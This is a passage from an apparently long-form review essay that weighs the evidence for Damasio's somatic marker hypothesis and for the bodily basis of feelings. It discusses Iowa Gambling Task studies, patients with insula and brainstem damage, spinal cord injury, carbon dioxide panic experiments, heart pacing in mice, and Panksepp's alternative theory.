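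Bechara and colleagues argued that somatic markers also explain reversal learning, because a person needs an emotional stop signal to give up a rewarded habit. They may be right, but if every signal that stops a habit counts as a marker, we learn little about the body from the hypothesis. More usefully, they note that some patients who manage reversals in simpler tasks still fail the Iowa game, and that patients move away from a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but return to it sooner and more often. A mathematical model of the patients' choices suggests that they rely mainly on the latest outcome and give too little weight to earlier ones. A missing marker is only one possible cause of this difficulty in combining experiences over time.

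Fellows and Farah found that patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, did as badly on the gambling task as those with ventromedial damage. Bechara and colleagues accept this and attribute it to poor working memory. This is plausible, but it means that a low score doesn't show that someone lacks markers. A patient known as RMB also did badly, although RMB's reported and physiological emotional reactions to pictures seemed normal.

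The newest meta-analysis of brain injury and the Iowa game does not resolve the matter. In *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task*, Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues (2025) combined 25 studies of patients with injuries in many parts of the brain. The patients' total scores were 0.57 standard deviations below those of healthy people, a moderate difference, and 0.93 below when the cause was something like a stroke rather than a blow to the head. Patients and healthy people did not differ on the first 20 cards, when players know little about the decks. But smaller studies tended to report larger deficits, and when Moore and colleagues corrected for this, the overall difference fell to 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.59 below healthy players to 0.20 above them.

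The 25 studies provided too little data to compare brain regions, and they did not include the Iowa group's original papers. Individual studies that compare regions have conflicting results. Wang and colleagues tested 27 patients with ventromedial damage and 29 with dorsolateral damage, and found a significant deficit only in the ventromedial group. Besnard and colleagues found no deficit in 15 patients with prefrontal damage. There is reasonable evidence that brain injury can make people worse at the game, but not that the ventromedial cortex has the special role the hypothesis gives it.

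### What sweating before a choice means

Healthy players sweat most before they draw from a bad deck, so if this anticipatory sweating is a warning, they ignored it on those draws. When a warning works, the player considers deck B, becomes uneasy and draws from D, but the researchers record the response as one to deck D. Dunn and colleagues point out that players can consider several decks before each draw, and that someone could even read the data as evidence that markers lead to bad choices.

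The sweating may also reflect how much is at stake. Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks but now sweated more before drawing from them. Damasio and his colleagues replied that markers can be positive as well as negative, or that the players had felt the danger of a large loss and overridden it. Either is possible, but skin conductance doesn't reliably distinguish pleasant from unpleasant states, so the measurements can't show which is right.

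*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) is the newest meta-analysis of these responses in healthy people. In 15 studies with 1,147 participants, people with stronger anticipatory responses tended to play better. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in sweating accounted for about 5 percent of the differences in performance. The hypothesis also predicts stronger responses before bad decks than before good ones. In eight studies with 678 participants, this effect was only 0.10, or about 1 percent of the variation. The effect was very large in two studies with 12 students each, but only 0.09 in one with 445 people. Simonovic and colleagues think some negative results have probably gone unpublished.

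Even a reliable correlation between people would not show that markers guide choices. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, object that most researchers average each player's responses over the whole game. People who are more engaged may both sweat more and play better. Fourteen of the 15 studies in the first meta-analysis subtracted each player's responses to good decks from those to bad decks, which should remove some of this general arousal. They still compared one person with another, whereas the hypothesis is about what happens within one person before one draw. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues propose separating the two with a model of this form:

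log-odds of drawing from a bad deck = baseline + a × draw number + b × player's average response + c × (response before this draw − player's average response)

The term a covers learning during the game, and b covers differences in how much people sweat. Only c concerns the effect of a marker on a particular choice. If unusually strong sweating makes a player avoid the bad decks, c should be negative. The original finding that players sweat more before drawing from bad decks suggests, if anything, a positive c.

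Experiments with other games have also given little support to this part of the hypothesis. Jarrett's *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* (2017) describes three studies by Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow in which people pumped up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned points, which the player lost if the balloon burst. People sweated more after a burst, as Damasio would expect, but their sweating did not predict whether they would go on pumping. In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, Wright and Rakow had two groups of 36 people choose repeatedly between two options, and changed the chances of winning without warning. Sweating before a choice again did not reliably predict good choices. Losses caused more sweating than wins in one group but less in the other.

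Having markers evidently doesn't guarantee good play either. In *Does autonomic arousal distinguish good and bad decision-making?*, Jenkinson, Baker and colleagues tested 41 healthy people and found no robust difference in skin conductance between good and poor players. They also cite Iowa studies in which 20 to 37 percent of healthy people played as badly as the patients, despite sweating before drawing from bad decks. Bechara's explanation is that these people like taking risks and override their markers. This is compatible with markers being one influence among several, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because people with the same bodily response can now be expected to play either well or badly.

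### Players with fewer signals from the body

If markers come from the body, people whose brains receive less information from it should play badly. North and O'Carroll (2001) tested patients with spinal cord injuries in the neck, at the sixth cervical vertebra, and found that they played as well as healthy people. Heims and colleagues (2004) tested six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that regulate the heart, sweat glands and other organs. Their bodies produced hardly any of the automatic responses that markers are supposed to consist of, yet they chose the good decks more often than healthy people did. The small sample can't explain why the difference was the opposite of the one expected.

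These patients still had some connections between body and brain. After a spinal injury, information can still reach the brain through hormones, the face and the vagus nerve, which connects the internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. Patients with autonomic failure can still sense their muscles. Both groups might also use the as-if loop. Whether these patients feel emotions as strongly as before is a separate question, because a marker may not have to be felt to guide a decision.

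The as-if loop is a less convincing answer than it seems. Dunn and colleagues cite brain scans of 15 patients with autonomic failure that showed less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate, regions that the loop needs. Bechara suggested in 2004 that the brain uses the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. Outcomes in the Iowa game are uncertain, especially at the beginning, so by his account the as-if loop shouldn't have been enough.

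Some evidence does support the body loop. Twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces signals from the body to the brain, played slightly worse than healthy people, but the Iowa group had published this result only in conference abstracts when Dunn and colleagues reviewed it. The group also tested epilepsy patients with implants that stimulate the vagus nerve. These patients improved more during the game when the implant was on, but did not do better overall. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues note that supporters of the hypothesis themselves regard the evidence for the body loop as the hypothesis's weakest part.

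Markers could still consist of bodily states that the brain simulates through the "as-if loop". Dunn and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a person who has lost both this loop and every signal from the body. Until the theory specifies when the brain relies on the loop and when it relies on signals from the body, good performance on the gambling task by someone with a damaged body reveals little about whether the theory is true.

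### Different hypotheses with the same name

Damasio has used the name "somatic marker hypothesis" for several claims. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, distinguishes two of them. The general hypothesis is that people need bodily states to have preferences and make decisions at all, which fits Elliot's hours of indecision over restaurants. The specific one is that bodily states help people anticipate the long-term results of their options, which fits his disastrous business partnership. Colombetti argues that the Iowa game supports neither, and that the general hypothesis is so broad that it isn't clear what would count against it.

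The patients' behaviour in the game makes a strong version of the general hypothesis unlikely. They had no anticipatory responses, but they kept drawing cards and consistently preferred the wrong decks. Fellows and Farah found that the patients took no longer over each choice than healthy people did.

Linquist and Bartol divide decisions more finely. A person notices that there is something to decide, thinks of options, finds relevant considerations, stops looking for more, gives the options values, ranks them, and then acts. Markers might make any of the six steps before action faster, more accurate or both, and might be either necessary or merely helpful, which gives 36 hypotheses. Markers might also be necessary or helpful for motivating the action, which brings the total to 38.

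These distinctions matter because Elliot did well on several of the steps. He thought of plenty of options and consequences, and the examiners found his answers to moral dilemmas sensible. Linquist and Bartol conclude that markers, if they have a role, probably help people notice decisions or carry them out. They cite an early description of Elliot in which Damasio and Paul Eslinger wrote that nothing seemed to propel him into washing, eating or going to work when he woke up. The Iowa game can't test whether someone notices decisions or thinks of options, since every card is an obvious decision and the options are always the same four decks.

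Elliot is only one patient, and answering questions about a stranger's dilemma is different from deciding what to do with your own savings. He might have been able to say which option was better without caring about it himself. But the patients in the 1997 study who knew which decks were bad and still drew from them had a similar problem. Their difficulty seems to have come after they understood the situation, which gives some support to the idea that bodily markers play a role in motivation.

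### What a marker is

The experiments don't settle what a marker is. It may be information about what to expect from an option, and such information can be wrong. After five lucky cards from deck B, a player might have a positive marker for a deck that loses money. Bechara and colleagues accept that emotions can mislead, and say that patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people in some tasks. Because a marker can be wrong about the deck, it meets one important condition for being a mental representation. Its content would be the deck's prospects, and its vehicle would be a state of the body or the brain's simulation of one.

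On this reading, markers are part of cognition in the broad sense. Following a marker and calculating the odds would be two ways of estimating the same thing, one quick and rough and the other slow and explicit. The estimate doesn't require a body, since a computer can run the mathematical model of the patients' choices, which updates an expected value for each deck after every card. The body would matter only if the human brain used it to store or transmit the estimate, and evidence from patients with spinal injuries and autonomic failure makes this doubtful for the Iowa game.

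Half of the patients in the 1997 study could tell the experimenters which decks were bad, yet they went on choosing them. It is hard to see why a marker that only repeated this information would have helped them. To guide decisions as Damasio proposes, a marker must also make a person less inclined to choose a bad deck. The patients' behavior is the best reason the experiments offer for separating emotion from reasoning, but the argument depends on very few patients, and on their failure not being one of reversal learning.

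That inclination could be entirely unconscious. The experiments also come closest to measuring an unconscious bias, because skin conductance records a bodily response whether or not the person feels anything. In Damasio's terms, though, the bodily response is the emotion, not the feeling. If it guides decisions without being felt, the Iowa results support his claim that emotion helps people decide but not his claim that feelings do. The claim in the 2005 reply that markers help "conscious or not" makes this problem worse. If a marker has the same effect either way, feeling it adds nothing to the decision. The claim also conflicts with Singer and Damasio's argument that homeostatic feelings must be conscious to guide behaviour, unless hunger and thirst work differently from markers.

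In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio defines markers as felt states, "a special instance of feelings generated from secondary emotions". On this reading, the woman who once lost money on a loan feels uneasy about the next one, which gives her a reason to refuse. She can also think about her unease and decide that the new acquaintance only reminds her of the old one. Feeling and reasoning would then be distinct but influence each other, as Damasio usually describes them. But he adds that markers sometimes operate covertly, and since 2021 he has held that all feelings are conscious. A covert marker therefore can't be a feeling in his current sense.

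The 1997 experiment could not test this reading, because the group asked players what they knew about the decks and not what they felt. To test it, researchers would have to ask players how uneasy they were before each draw, and see whether their unease predicted the next choice better than sweating and knowledge of the decks did.

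## Which parts of the body and brain feelings depend on

The Iowa experiments were mainly about how people make decisions. Other researchers have studied feelings in people who have lost part of the brain or many of the signals it normally receives from the body. If feelings are experiences of body maps, they should change when such a loss damages the maps or deprives them of information.

Damasio has changed his mind about where the important maps are. In 1994 he emphasised the cortex, especially on the right side. In *The nature of feelings*, Damasio and Carvalho (2013) place the basis of feelings at every level of the nervous system and give a large role to the upper brainstem. The brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord, and many signals from the body's interior pass through it on their way to the cortex.

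### People without an insula

The insula is the main cortical target of those signals, and the neuroanatomist Bud Craig argued that conscious feeling arises there. On his view, the back of the insula maps the state of the body, and the front combines this map with the person's emotions and surroundings. Craig (2009), in *Insula What You Feel & Consciousness*, cites an experiment in which the front of the insula became active when researchers painlessly stretched each volunteer's oesophagus, and also when the volunteers saw fearful faces. Doing both at once had a disproportionately large effect.

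Brain imaging can show that a region is active during a feeling, but not that the feeling requires it. In *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013) examined a patient in whom herpes encephalitis, a viral brain infection, had destroyed the insula on both sides. They found all aspects of feeling intact. They proposed that the brainstem produces basic feelings and that the cortex maps the body a second time, mainly to connect feelings with processes such as decision-making and imagination.

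Researchers have more exact measurements from another survivor of herpes encephalitis, known as Roger. He has lost 90 percent of his insula, 99 percent of his anterior cingulate and both amygdalas. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) had him put a hand into ice water four times on different days. A curtain hid the hand, and nobody told him beforehand whether the water would be warm or cold. In some trials he rated how intense the pain was, and in others how unpleasant it was. The researchers explained the difference by comparing intensity to the volume of a radio, and unpleasantness to how much the noise bothers the listener.

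Roger rated the ice water 10 out of 10 in three trials and 8.7 in the other, while he rated warm water close to zero. He pulled his hand out of the ice water after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. Those men were 29 years old on average and Roger was 55, so the comparison doesn't prove that his pain was abnormally strong, but he certainly felt pain and minded it.

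The insula may still contribute to feelings in a healthy brain. In 2009 Sahib Khalsa and colleagues gave Roger a drug that speeds up the heart, and he noticed the change about as well as healthy people did. After the researchers numbed the skin of his chest, he could no longer notice it, though healthy people still could, so he had apparently been relying on touch. Other patients may also use alternative routes, so a brain region may normally contribute to a feeling even if the feeling survives damage to that region.

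Several studies have found partial losses of feeling after damage to the insula. *The Insula and Evaluative Processes* compared people with insula damage to people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The insula patients found both pleasant and unpleasant pictures less arousing, and gave much weaker ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant they were. Kirsch, Besharati and colleagues (2020), in *Damage to the right insula disrupts the perception of affective touch*, studied 59 patients with strokes in the right half of the brain and found that insula damage interfered with the perception of pleasant touch. Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2015), in *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion*, found that three patients with damage to the right insula were less sensitive to emotions in other people's faces. This is a weaker test of feeling, because recognising an emotion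 in someone else doesn't require having it.

There is older evidence that insula damage can remove the suffering from pain but leave the sensation. Patients with pain asymbolia say that something hurts but don't seem upset or pull away. One group of researchers described this condition in six stroke patients, each with damage to one insula. Feinstein and colleagues point out that the damage often extended into neighbouring areas and that nobody has replicated the finding. Damage to the back of the insula and the adjacent cortex can even cause severe chronic pain.

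Roger and the patient of Damasio and colleagues are strong evidence against the view that all feeling takes place in the insula, but weaker evidence that feelings are unchanged after insula damage. Roger has such severe amnesia that the researchers repeated the instructions every 30 seconds, and a person with a poor memory may not notice that their feelings have gradually weakened. Both patients also still had other areas of cortex that map the body.

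### Children born without most of the cortex

Children with hydranencephaly lose most of the cerebral cortex before birth, often because of a stroke, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem usually survives. Doctors have often assumed that these children are in a vegetative state, awake but unconscious.

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker joined an online group for families of children with little or no cerebral cortex, and spent a week with five of the families. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) describes children who smiled and laughed, arched their backs and cried when something displeased them, and preferred certain toys and tunes. Play with a familiar adult could take a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Neurologists who examined four other such children at home in the 1990s judged all four to be conscious.

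In *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) surveyed 108 caregivers recruited through support groups. Of those who answered each question, 96 percent said the child in their care felt pain, 89 percent that the child smiled, and 91 percent that the child knew the immediate family. When asked about the child's general mood, 59 percent chose "happy".

Parents might exaggerate what their children can do. Aleman and Merker reply that 91 percent of the parents said they had never seen their child touch or turn to a part of the body that hurt, and 74 percent said their child didn't hug or kiss, although most parents would have been glad to report either. This makes it more likely that the parents described behaviour honestly, but it doesn't show that they interpreted it correctly. When asked how they knew their child felt pain, most mentioned crying.

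Most of these children also have some cortex left, which could be responsible for their abilities. Merker thinks this is unlikely because visual cortex survives more often than auditory cortex, yet the children generally hear better than they see. He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She smiled, and an examination after her death found that she had no brain tissue above the thalamus and that her thalamus hadn't worked.

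Adults who suddenly lose the function of most of the cortex usually end up in a vegetative state. Merker explains the difference between them and children with hydranencephaly by saying that an adult's brainstem has come to depend on signals from the cortex, while the children's brainstems developed without them. This is plausible, but it means evidence from these children can't show whether an adult's feelings would survive without the cortex.

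A bigger problem is that Damasio counts crying and smiling as part of emotion, and he holds that emotions can occur without feelings. The children react to people and to pain in an organised way, but this doesn't rule out that the brainstem produces these reactions while the child feels nothing. A spoken report like Roger's would help, but speech requires cortex, so nobody without a cortex could give one.

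*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a post on a philosophy blog, suggests checking whether the children's sleep has phases like ordinary dreaming and dreamless sleep. That probably wouldn't settle the question either. Cats still go through periods that resemble dreaming sleep after surgeons disconnect their brainstem from the rest of the brain, so the phases could occur without any dreaming.

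### Damage to the brainstem

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed large pieces of cortex from epilepsy patients under local anaesthetic, and they kept talking to him. Much smaller injuries to the brainstem can eliminate consciousness. Merker recounts how Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun discovered in the late 1940s that stimulating small groups of cells there activates the whole cortex. Experimental damage in the same places made animals sleepy or even comatose.

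In a 2003 study, Josef Parvizi and Damasio examined 47 people with brainstem strokes. All nine who were in a coma had damage to the upper brainstem. In a 2016 study, David Fischer and colleagues compared 12 patients whose brainstem injuries had caused a coma with 24 whose injuries hadn't. Ten of the coma patients had damage to the same small area of the brainstem, compared with only one of the other patients.

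The upper brainstem is important, as Damasio's theory requires, but it may only keep the cortex awake, the way a power supply keeps a computer running. Fischer and colleagues found that in healthy people, activity in this small area rises and falls with activity in two cortical regions, one in the front of the insula and one in the anterior cingulate. Consciousness may normally depend on all three regions working together. A coma caused by brainstem damage ends thoughts as well as feelings, so it doesn't show that the brainstem has a special connection with feelings.

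### Feelings after a spinal cord injury

A spinal cord injury can block most signals from the body below it, and a higher injury cuts off more of the body. If feelings depend on these signals, people with high injuries should have weaker feelings.

In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who was himself paralysed, interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries and asked them to compare their emotional lives before and after the injury. Most said that fear, anger and sexual excitement had become weaker, and the change tended to be greater in men with injuries higher on the spine. One man said he still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, but without the old heat, and called it "a mental kind of anger". His description closely resembles what James expected to be left of rage without the bodily feelings. The men also said they had become more sentimental and cried more easily. Tears and a lump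 in the throat involve parts of the body above the injury.

Hohmann's study has serious weaknesses. The men were recalling feelings from years earlier, and they had since grown older and lived more sheltered lives. In a 1988 study, Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher therefore compared people with spinal injuries to both other wheelchair users and people with no disability. The injured people often said that their emotions, including fear, were as strong as before the injury or stronger. People with less feedback from the body showed some signs of feeling certain emotions less intensely, but strong emotions clearly did not require normal feedback.

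Later results conflict too. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* (2022) cites several studies in which people with spinal cord injuries reported weaker emotions. In one, people with complete injuries between the lower neck and the upper chest had less intense emotions if they were less aware of their heartbeat. In another, people injured higher up the spine reported less arousal at sexual pictures than people injured lower down. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses a study by Pistoia and colleagues, in which people with complete injuries recognised emotions in faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes. But Pilar Cobos and colleagues found in 2002 that injured patients' emotional responses to pictures were not generally weaker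 than those of uninjured people.

A spinal injury does more than cut off information from the body, so its effects on feeling are hard to interpret. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) notes that the sympathetic nervous system can become overactive when the brain loses control of it, and that changes spread through most of the central nervous system. The injury also leaves open other routes from the body to the brain, which is why these patients' normal performance on the Iowa Gambling Task was hard to interpret too.

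Together, the studies suggest that signals from the body can make some emotions more intense. They don't support James's stronger claim that no emotion is left without these signals, but they can't refute it either, because none of the patients had lost all such signals. Damasio's theory, with its two loops, can accommodate both the strong feelings and the weak ones.

### Carbon dioxide and panic

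Researchers can also cause a bodily change and see whether a feeling follows. *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity* (Griez, Colasanti and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 64 healthy people inhaled air with 0, 9, 17.5 or 35 percent carbon dioxide. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which mixture was which. People felt worse at higher concentrations, and their descriptions matched the psychiatric definition of panic. Older people were less sensitive to the gas.

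In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues gave the 35 percent mixture to three women with a rare genetic disease that had destroyed their amygdalas. One, known as SM, had shown no fear of snakes, spiders or a haunted house in earlier studies. All three women had panic attacks, compared with three of 12 healthy people. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), the women gasped, tried to tear off their masks, and afterwards described sensations that were completely new to them.

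Before an inhalation, the healthy people's bodies showed signs of nervous anticipation, but the women's did not. The amygdala therefore seems to matter for recognising or expecting a threat, but not for feeling fear. This supports Damasio's separation of the regions that trigger an emotion from those involved in feeling it. It also fits his view that a disturbance inside the body can lead to a feeling without any external threat.

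The experiment is less informative about feedback from the body. Carbon dioxide quickly makes the blood more acidic, and cells in the brainstem detect this directly. The women may have panicked because of that signal, because they felt themselves gasping, or because they thought they were suffocating. Feinstein said they were "scared for their lives", which suggests they had thoughts about what was happening as well as bodily sensations.

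### Speeding up a mouse's heart

In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Stanford changed the heart's rhythm much more precisely. They used a virus to give mice's heart muscle a light-sensitive protein, then fitted the mice with vests containing a lamp. Each flash made the heart beat. The researchers raised the rate to 900 beats per minute for half a second out of every two seconds. The light had no effect on the hearts of control mice without the protein.

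The mice didn't avoid the side of a box where their hearts raced, so the sensation was apparently not unpleasant in itself. But on a raised, cross-shaped maze, they spent less time than control mice on the two arms without walls. In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. Racing hearts made no difference until the researchers replaced the water with a mild electric shock after 10 percent of presses. Mice with racing hearts then pressed much less, and three of the eight stopped before the end of the session. The control mice kept pressing, and became similarly cautious only when shocks followed 30 percent of presses. Pacing the heart at 660 beats per minute, within the normal range for a mouse, didn't make mice more anxious.

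Neurons at the back of the insula became more active when the heart raced. When Hsueh and colleagues used another light to suppress them, all six mice finished the lever task despite the shocks, compared with one of six in the control group. Suppressing part of the prefrontal cortex didn't have this effect. Suppressing the insula while the heart beat normally didn't make mice braver, so the suppression seems to have blocked the heart's influence rather than fear in general.

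This is the clearest evidence so far that a change in one organ can alter emotional behaviour. Cannon's critics had only cruder methods, such as adrenaline injections, which affect many organs at once. But the mice couldn't say whether they felt anxious, and a racing heart affected their behaviour only where there was already some danger. The result also seems to conflict with the patients who still have feelings without an insula, but both findings can be true if the insula helps the brain use signals from the heart to judge risk, while other regions are enough to produce the feeling.

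### Whether the body can tell fear from anger

If the same racing heart accompanies different emotions, something else must determine which emotion a person feels. Cannon used this point against James. In 1962 the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that bodily arousal makes a state emotional, and that a thought, the person's explanation of the arousal, determines whether the state is fear, anger or joy.

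Schachter and Singer gave 184 male students an injection and told them it was a vitamin that might affect eyesight. Most received adrenaline, and the rest received salt water. They told some of the students who got adrenaline that it would make their hearts pound. They told the others nothing about side effects or gave them false ones to expect, such as numb feet. Each student then waited with an actor, who either played with paper planes and a hula hoop or acted furious about an insulting questionnaire. Schachter and Singer expected the students who couldn't explain their arousal to adopt the actor's mood.

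The results of this famous experiment were weak. With the playful actor, the uninformed students reported being happier than the informed students, who knew what to expect. But students who had received salt water were in between, and not significantly less happy than the uninformed students. With the angry actor, the uninformed students behaved more angrily than the informed ones, yet all the groups described themselves as more happy than angry.

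Attempts to repeat Schachter and Singer's experiment were less successful. Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo (1979) found that students with unexplained arousal were no happier in the company of a playful actor. In the same year, Christina Maslach produced arousal by hypnosis, and her participants tended to feel bad whichever actor they met. In a 1983 review, Rainer Reisenzein concluded that arousal from another source can intensify an emotion when people mistake the source. He found little support for the claims that emotions require arousal or that people label a neutral state. People seem to find unexplained arousal unpleasant, so it may not be neutral.

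The body could play a larger role in emotion than Schachter and Singer allowed if different emotions have different bodily patterns. Paul Ekman, Robert Levenson and Wallace Friesen reported such differences in 1983. They had 16 people, mostly professional actors, pose emotional expressions muscle by muscle and relive past emotions. When the participants posed the faces, their heart rates rose in both anger and fear, but their fingers became warmer in anger than in fear.

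Later work hasn't produced a reliable pattern for each emotion. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020) calls the idea that such patterns exist the "fingerprints hypothesis". On this hypothesis, anger has a typical pattern by which researchers could recognise it, though individual cases can differ. Erika Siegel and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a meta-analysis of 202 experiments that measured responses such as heart rate, sweating and breathing while healthy adults experienced emotions in the laboratory. The body usually responded, but the responses varied greatly within each emotion, and no emotion had a distinctive pattern. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (2020) says the meta-analysis could not confirm the hypothesis.

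Some studies have trained computer programs to tell emotions apart using bodily or brain measurements. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) explains why their success can be misleading. Researchers choose the emotion categories, select films or stories that produce the most typical cases, and then train the program to separate them. The program may learn what distinguishes those particular materials, and its success doesn't show that the categories would appear in the data if nobody had supplied them.

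Emotions induced in the laboratory are also mild, and the meta-analysis left out much of what Damasio means by the body, including hormones and posture. In 2000 he and his colleagues scanned the brains of about 40 people as they relived sadness, happiness, anger and fear. Regions that map and regulate the body, including the insula and parts of the brainstem, showed different patterns of activity for different emotions. But people recall different events when they relive anger and fear, so the patterns could reflect their thoughts and plans as well as maps of the body. The scans therefore can't show that the maps alone are enough to tell the emotions apart.

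Bodily measurements provide some information about feelings. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* links sweating and pupil size to how aroused a person is, and heart rate and facial muscles to whether the emotion is pleasant. This may be enough to explain a feeling of being well or unwell, but not the difference between fear and anger, which probably depends at least partly on how the person understands the situation.

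### Panksepp's alternative

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp agreed with Damasio that feelings arise deep in the brain and exist in other animals, but disagreed about what produces them. Damasio thinks they arise when the brain organises a bodily response and then maps its effects. Panksepp held that the circuits that organise emotional action generate the feeling themselves, without needing feedback from the body. He described seven such circuits, which he called SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC (the distress of separation) and PLAY.

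Panksepp's main evidence came from electrical stimulation. At certain sites in the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, a region in the upper brainstem, a weak current makes an animal attack or flee in a natural, well-coordinated way. Animals also work to turn the current on at some sites and off at others, which suggests the current feels good or bad to them. When surgeons have stimulated similar sites in human patients, some have reported sudden terror. Panksepp also found that rats still play after losing their cortex.

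Panksepp's theory makes some of the earlier findings easier to explain. Strong feelings after a spinal injury need no special mechanism if feelings of that kind don't come from the body. Fear and anger can feel different even when the heart behaves the same way, because different brain circuits produce them. The theory explains thirst and air hunger less well, because they depend on the brain detecting the state of the blood. Panksepp accepted that such feelings have their own bodily causes and treated them separately from emotions.

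Stimulation doesn't show which of the two theories is right, because it also changes the body. An animal that turns off the current might dislike its racing heart and tense muscles rather than the activity of the circuit. The mice in the Stanford experiment weren't bothered by a racing heart alone, which counts slightly against this explanation, but the heart is only part of the response. Damasio can also argue that the current activates body maps through the as-if loop. The periaqueductal grey both receives information about the body and organises responses, so mapping and action happen very close together there.

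A better test would activate one of Panksepp's circuits while blocking every map of the body, then check whether the feeling remained. Nobody can yet do this in a person who could report the result, and destroying the brainstem maps would probably cause a coma.

### How much of Damasio's theory is at stake

Patients with damage to the insula, a part of the cortex, still have feelings. This rules out an earlier version of Damasio's theory, which he no longer holds, that located all feeling in the insula. The finding is compatible with his current emphasis on the brainstem, and equally with Panksepp's theory. Children with hydranencephaly would be stronger evidence for both theories if we knew that they had feelings.

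The carbon dioxide experiments fit Damasio's account of homeostatic feelings, because the body must regulate breathing and the feeling gets worse as the disturbance grows. They do not show how the brain turns the disturbance into a feeling. The mouse experiment supports the more modest claim that signals from the body can influence emotions.

Damasio's account has the most difficulty with emotional feelings. The spinal injury studies suggest that feedback from the body often changes how strong an emotion is, but researchers have not found bodily patterns that are enough to determine which emotion it is. Damasio's 1994 definition partly allowed for this, because it included thoughts about the cause of the emotion along with the image of the body. But if those thoughts determine whether a feeling is fear or anger, an emotional feeling is not distinct from thinking in the way that thirst might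 be.

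## Whether a feeling represents the body or is mixed with it

Thirst seems a better candidate than fear for a feeling that is distinct from thinking. But a thirsty person's brain forms a map of a body short of water, and if thirst is the experience of that map, it seems to be another way of representing something, as thinking is. In 1994 Damasio said a feeling was an image of the body, comparable to a visual image. Since 2018 he has called it a hybrid of body and nervous system, and denied that it is a perception in the ordinary sense. If a feeling doesn't represent the body at all, the objection that it is a thought about the body fails.

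### From image to hybrid

In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio compared having a feeling to looking through a window at a landscape. The heart, lungs, gut and muscles are the objects in the landscape, and their activity at that moment is like the light, shadow and movement. A feeling is a momentary view of part of this landscape, and its content is the state of the body. Damasio thought the brain handled feelings in much the same way as sights and sounds, except that feelings were about the body and had more influence on the rest of the mind because they came first in development.

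By 2010, Damasio was describing the brain both as representing the body and as attached to it. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, quotes passages from *Self Comes to Mind* in which Damasio says that neurons are "about" the body and form "a neural double" of it. In the same book, Damasio stresses that the brain structures underlying the self are "inextricably attached" to the body. These descriptions are compatible, just as a fuel gauge can be attached to a tank and also represent how full it is.

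Damasio went further in his 2018 book, writing that the division between perceiver and perceived "breaks down" in feeling (quoted by Lundh). In 2021 he called feelings "hybrids, at home in both body and brain". Lundh suggests that feelings may emerge from body chemistry and nerve activity somewhat as water forms from hydrogen and oxygen. On that analogy, asking whether a feeling represents the body would be like asking whether water represents hydrogen.

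Yet Damasio has continued to describe feelings as representations of the body. *Interoception and the origin of feelings* (2021), written with Gil Carvalho, defines feelings as conscious events that "represent body states". It also treats the body as the object of interoception and the central nervous system as the source of the subject, although Damasio had written three years earlier that this division breaks down. In 2025, Singer and Damasio introduced the word "comingle" for the mixing of body and nerves, but their paper begins by tracing feelings to "the brain's representation of the body's internal state". In September 2026, Damasio told Nautilus that consciousness comes from "imagery of our interior". He seems to have added the hybrid model without giving up the image model.

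### Nerves without insulation

Damasio's main argument for the hybrid model concerns the nerves that carry signals from inside the body. Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath, called myelin, with small gaps in it. Electrical impulses travel quickly by jumping from gap to gap, and the sheath shields most of the fibre from the chemicals around it. In 2013 Damasio gave speeds of 14 to 60 metres per second for well-insulated fibres that carry signals about the outside world, and 1 to 8 metres per second for thin fibres with little or no myelin, which carry signals such as pain and temperature.

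The vagus nerve, which serves the internal organs, consists mostly of slow fibres. According to Singer and Damasio, about 80 percent of its fibres in mammals have no myelin and the rest have little. This anatomy is well established, but it is less certain what the lack of myelin allows the fibres to do.

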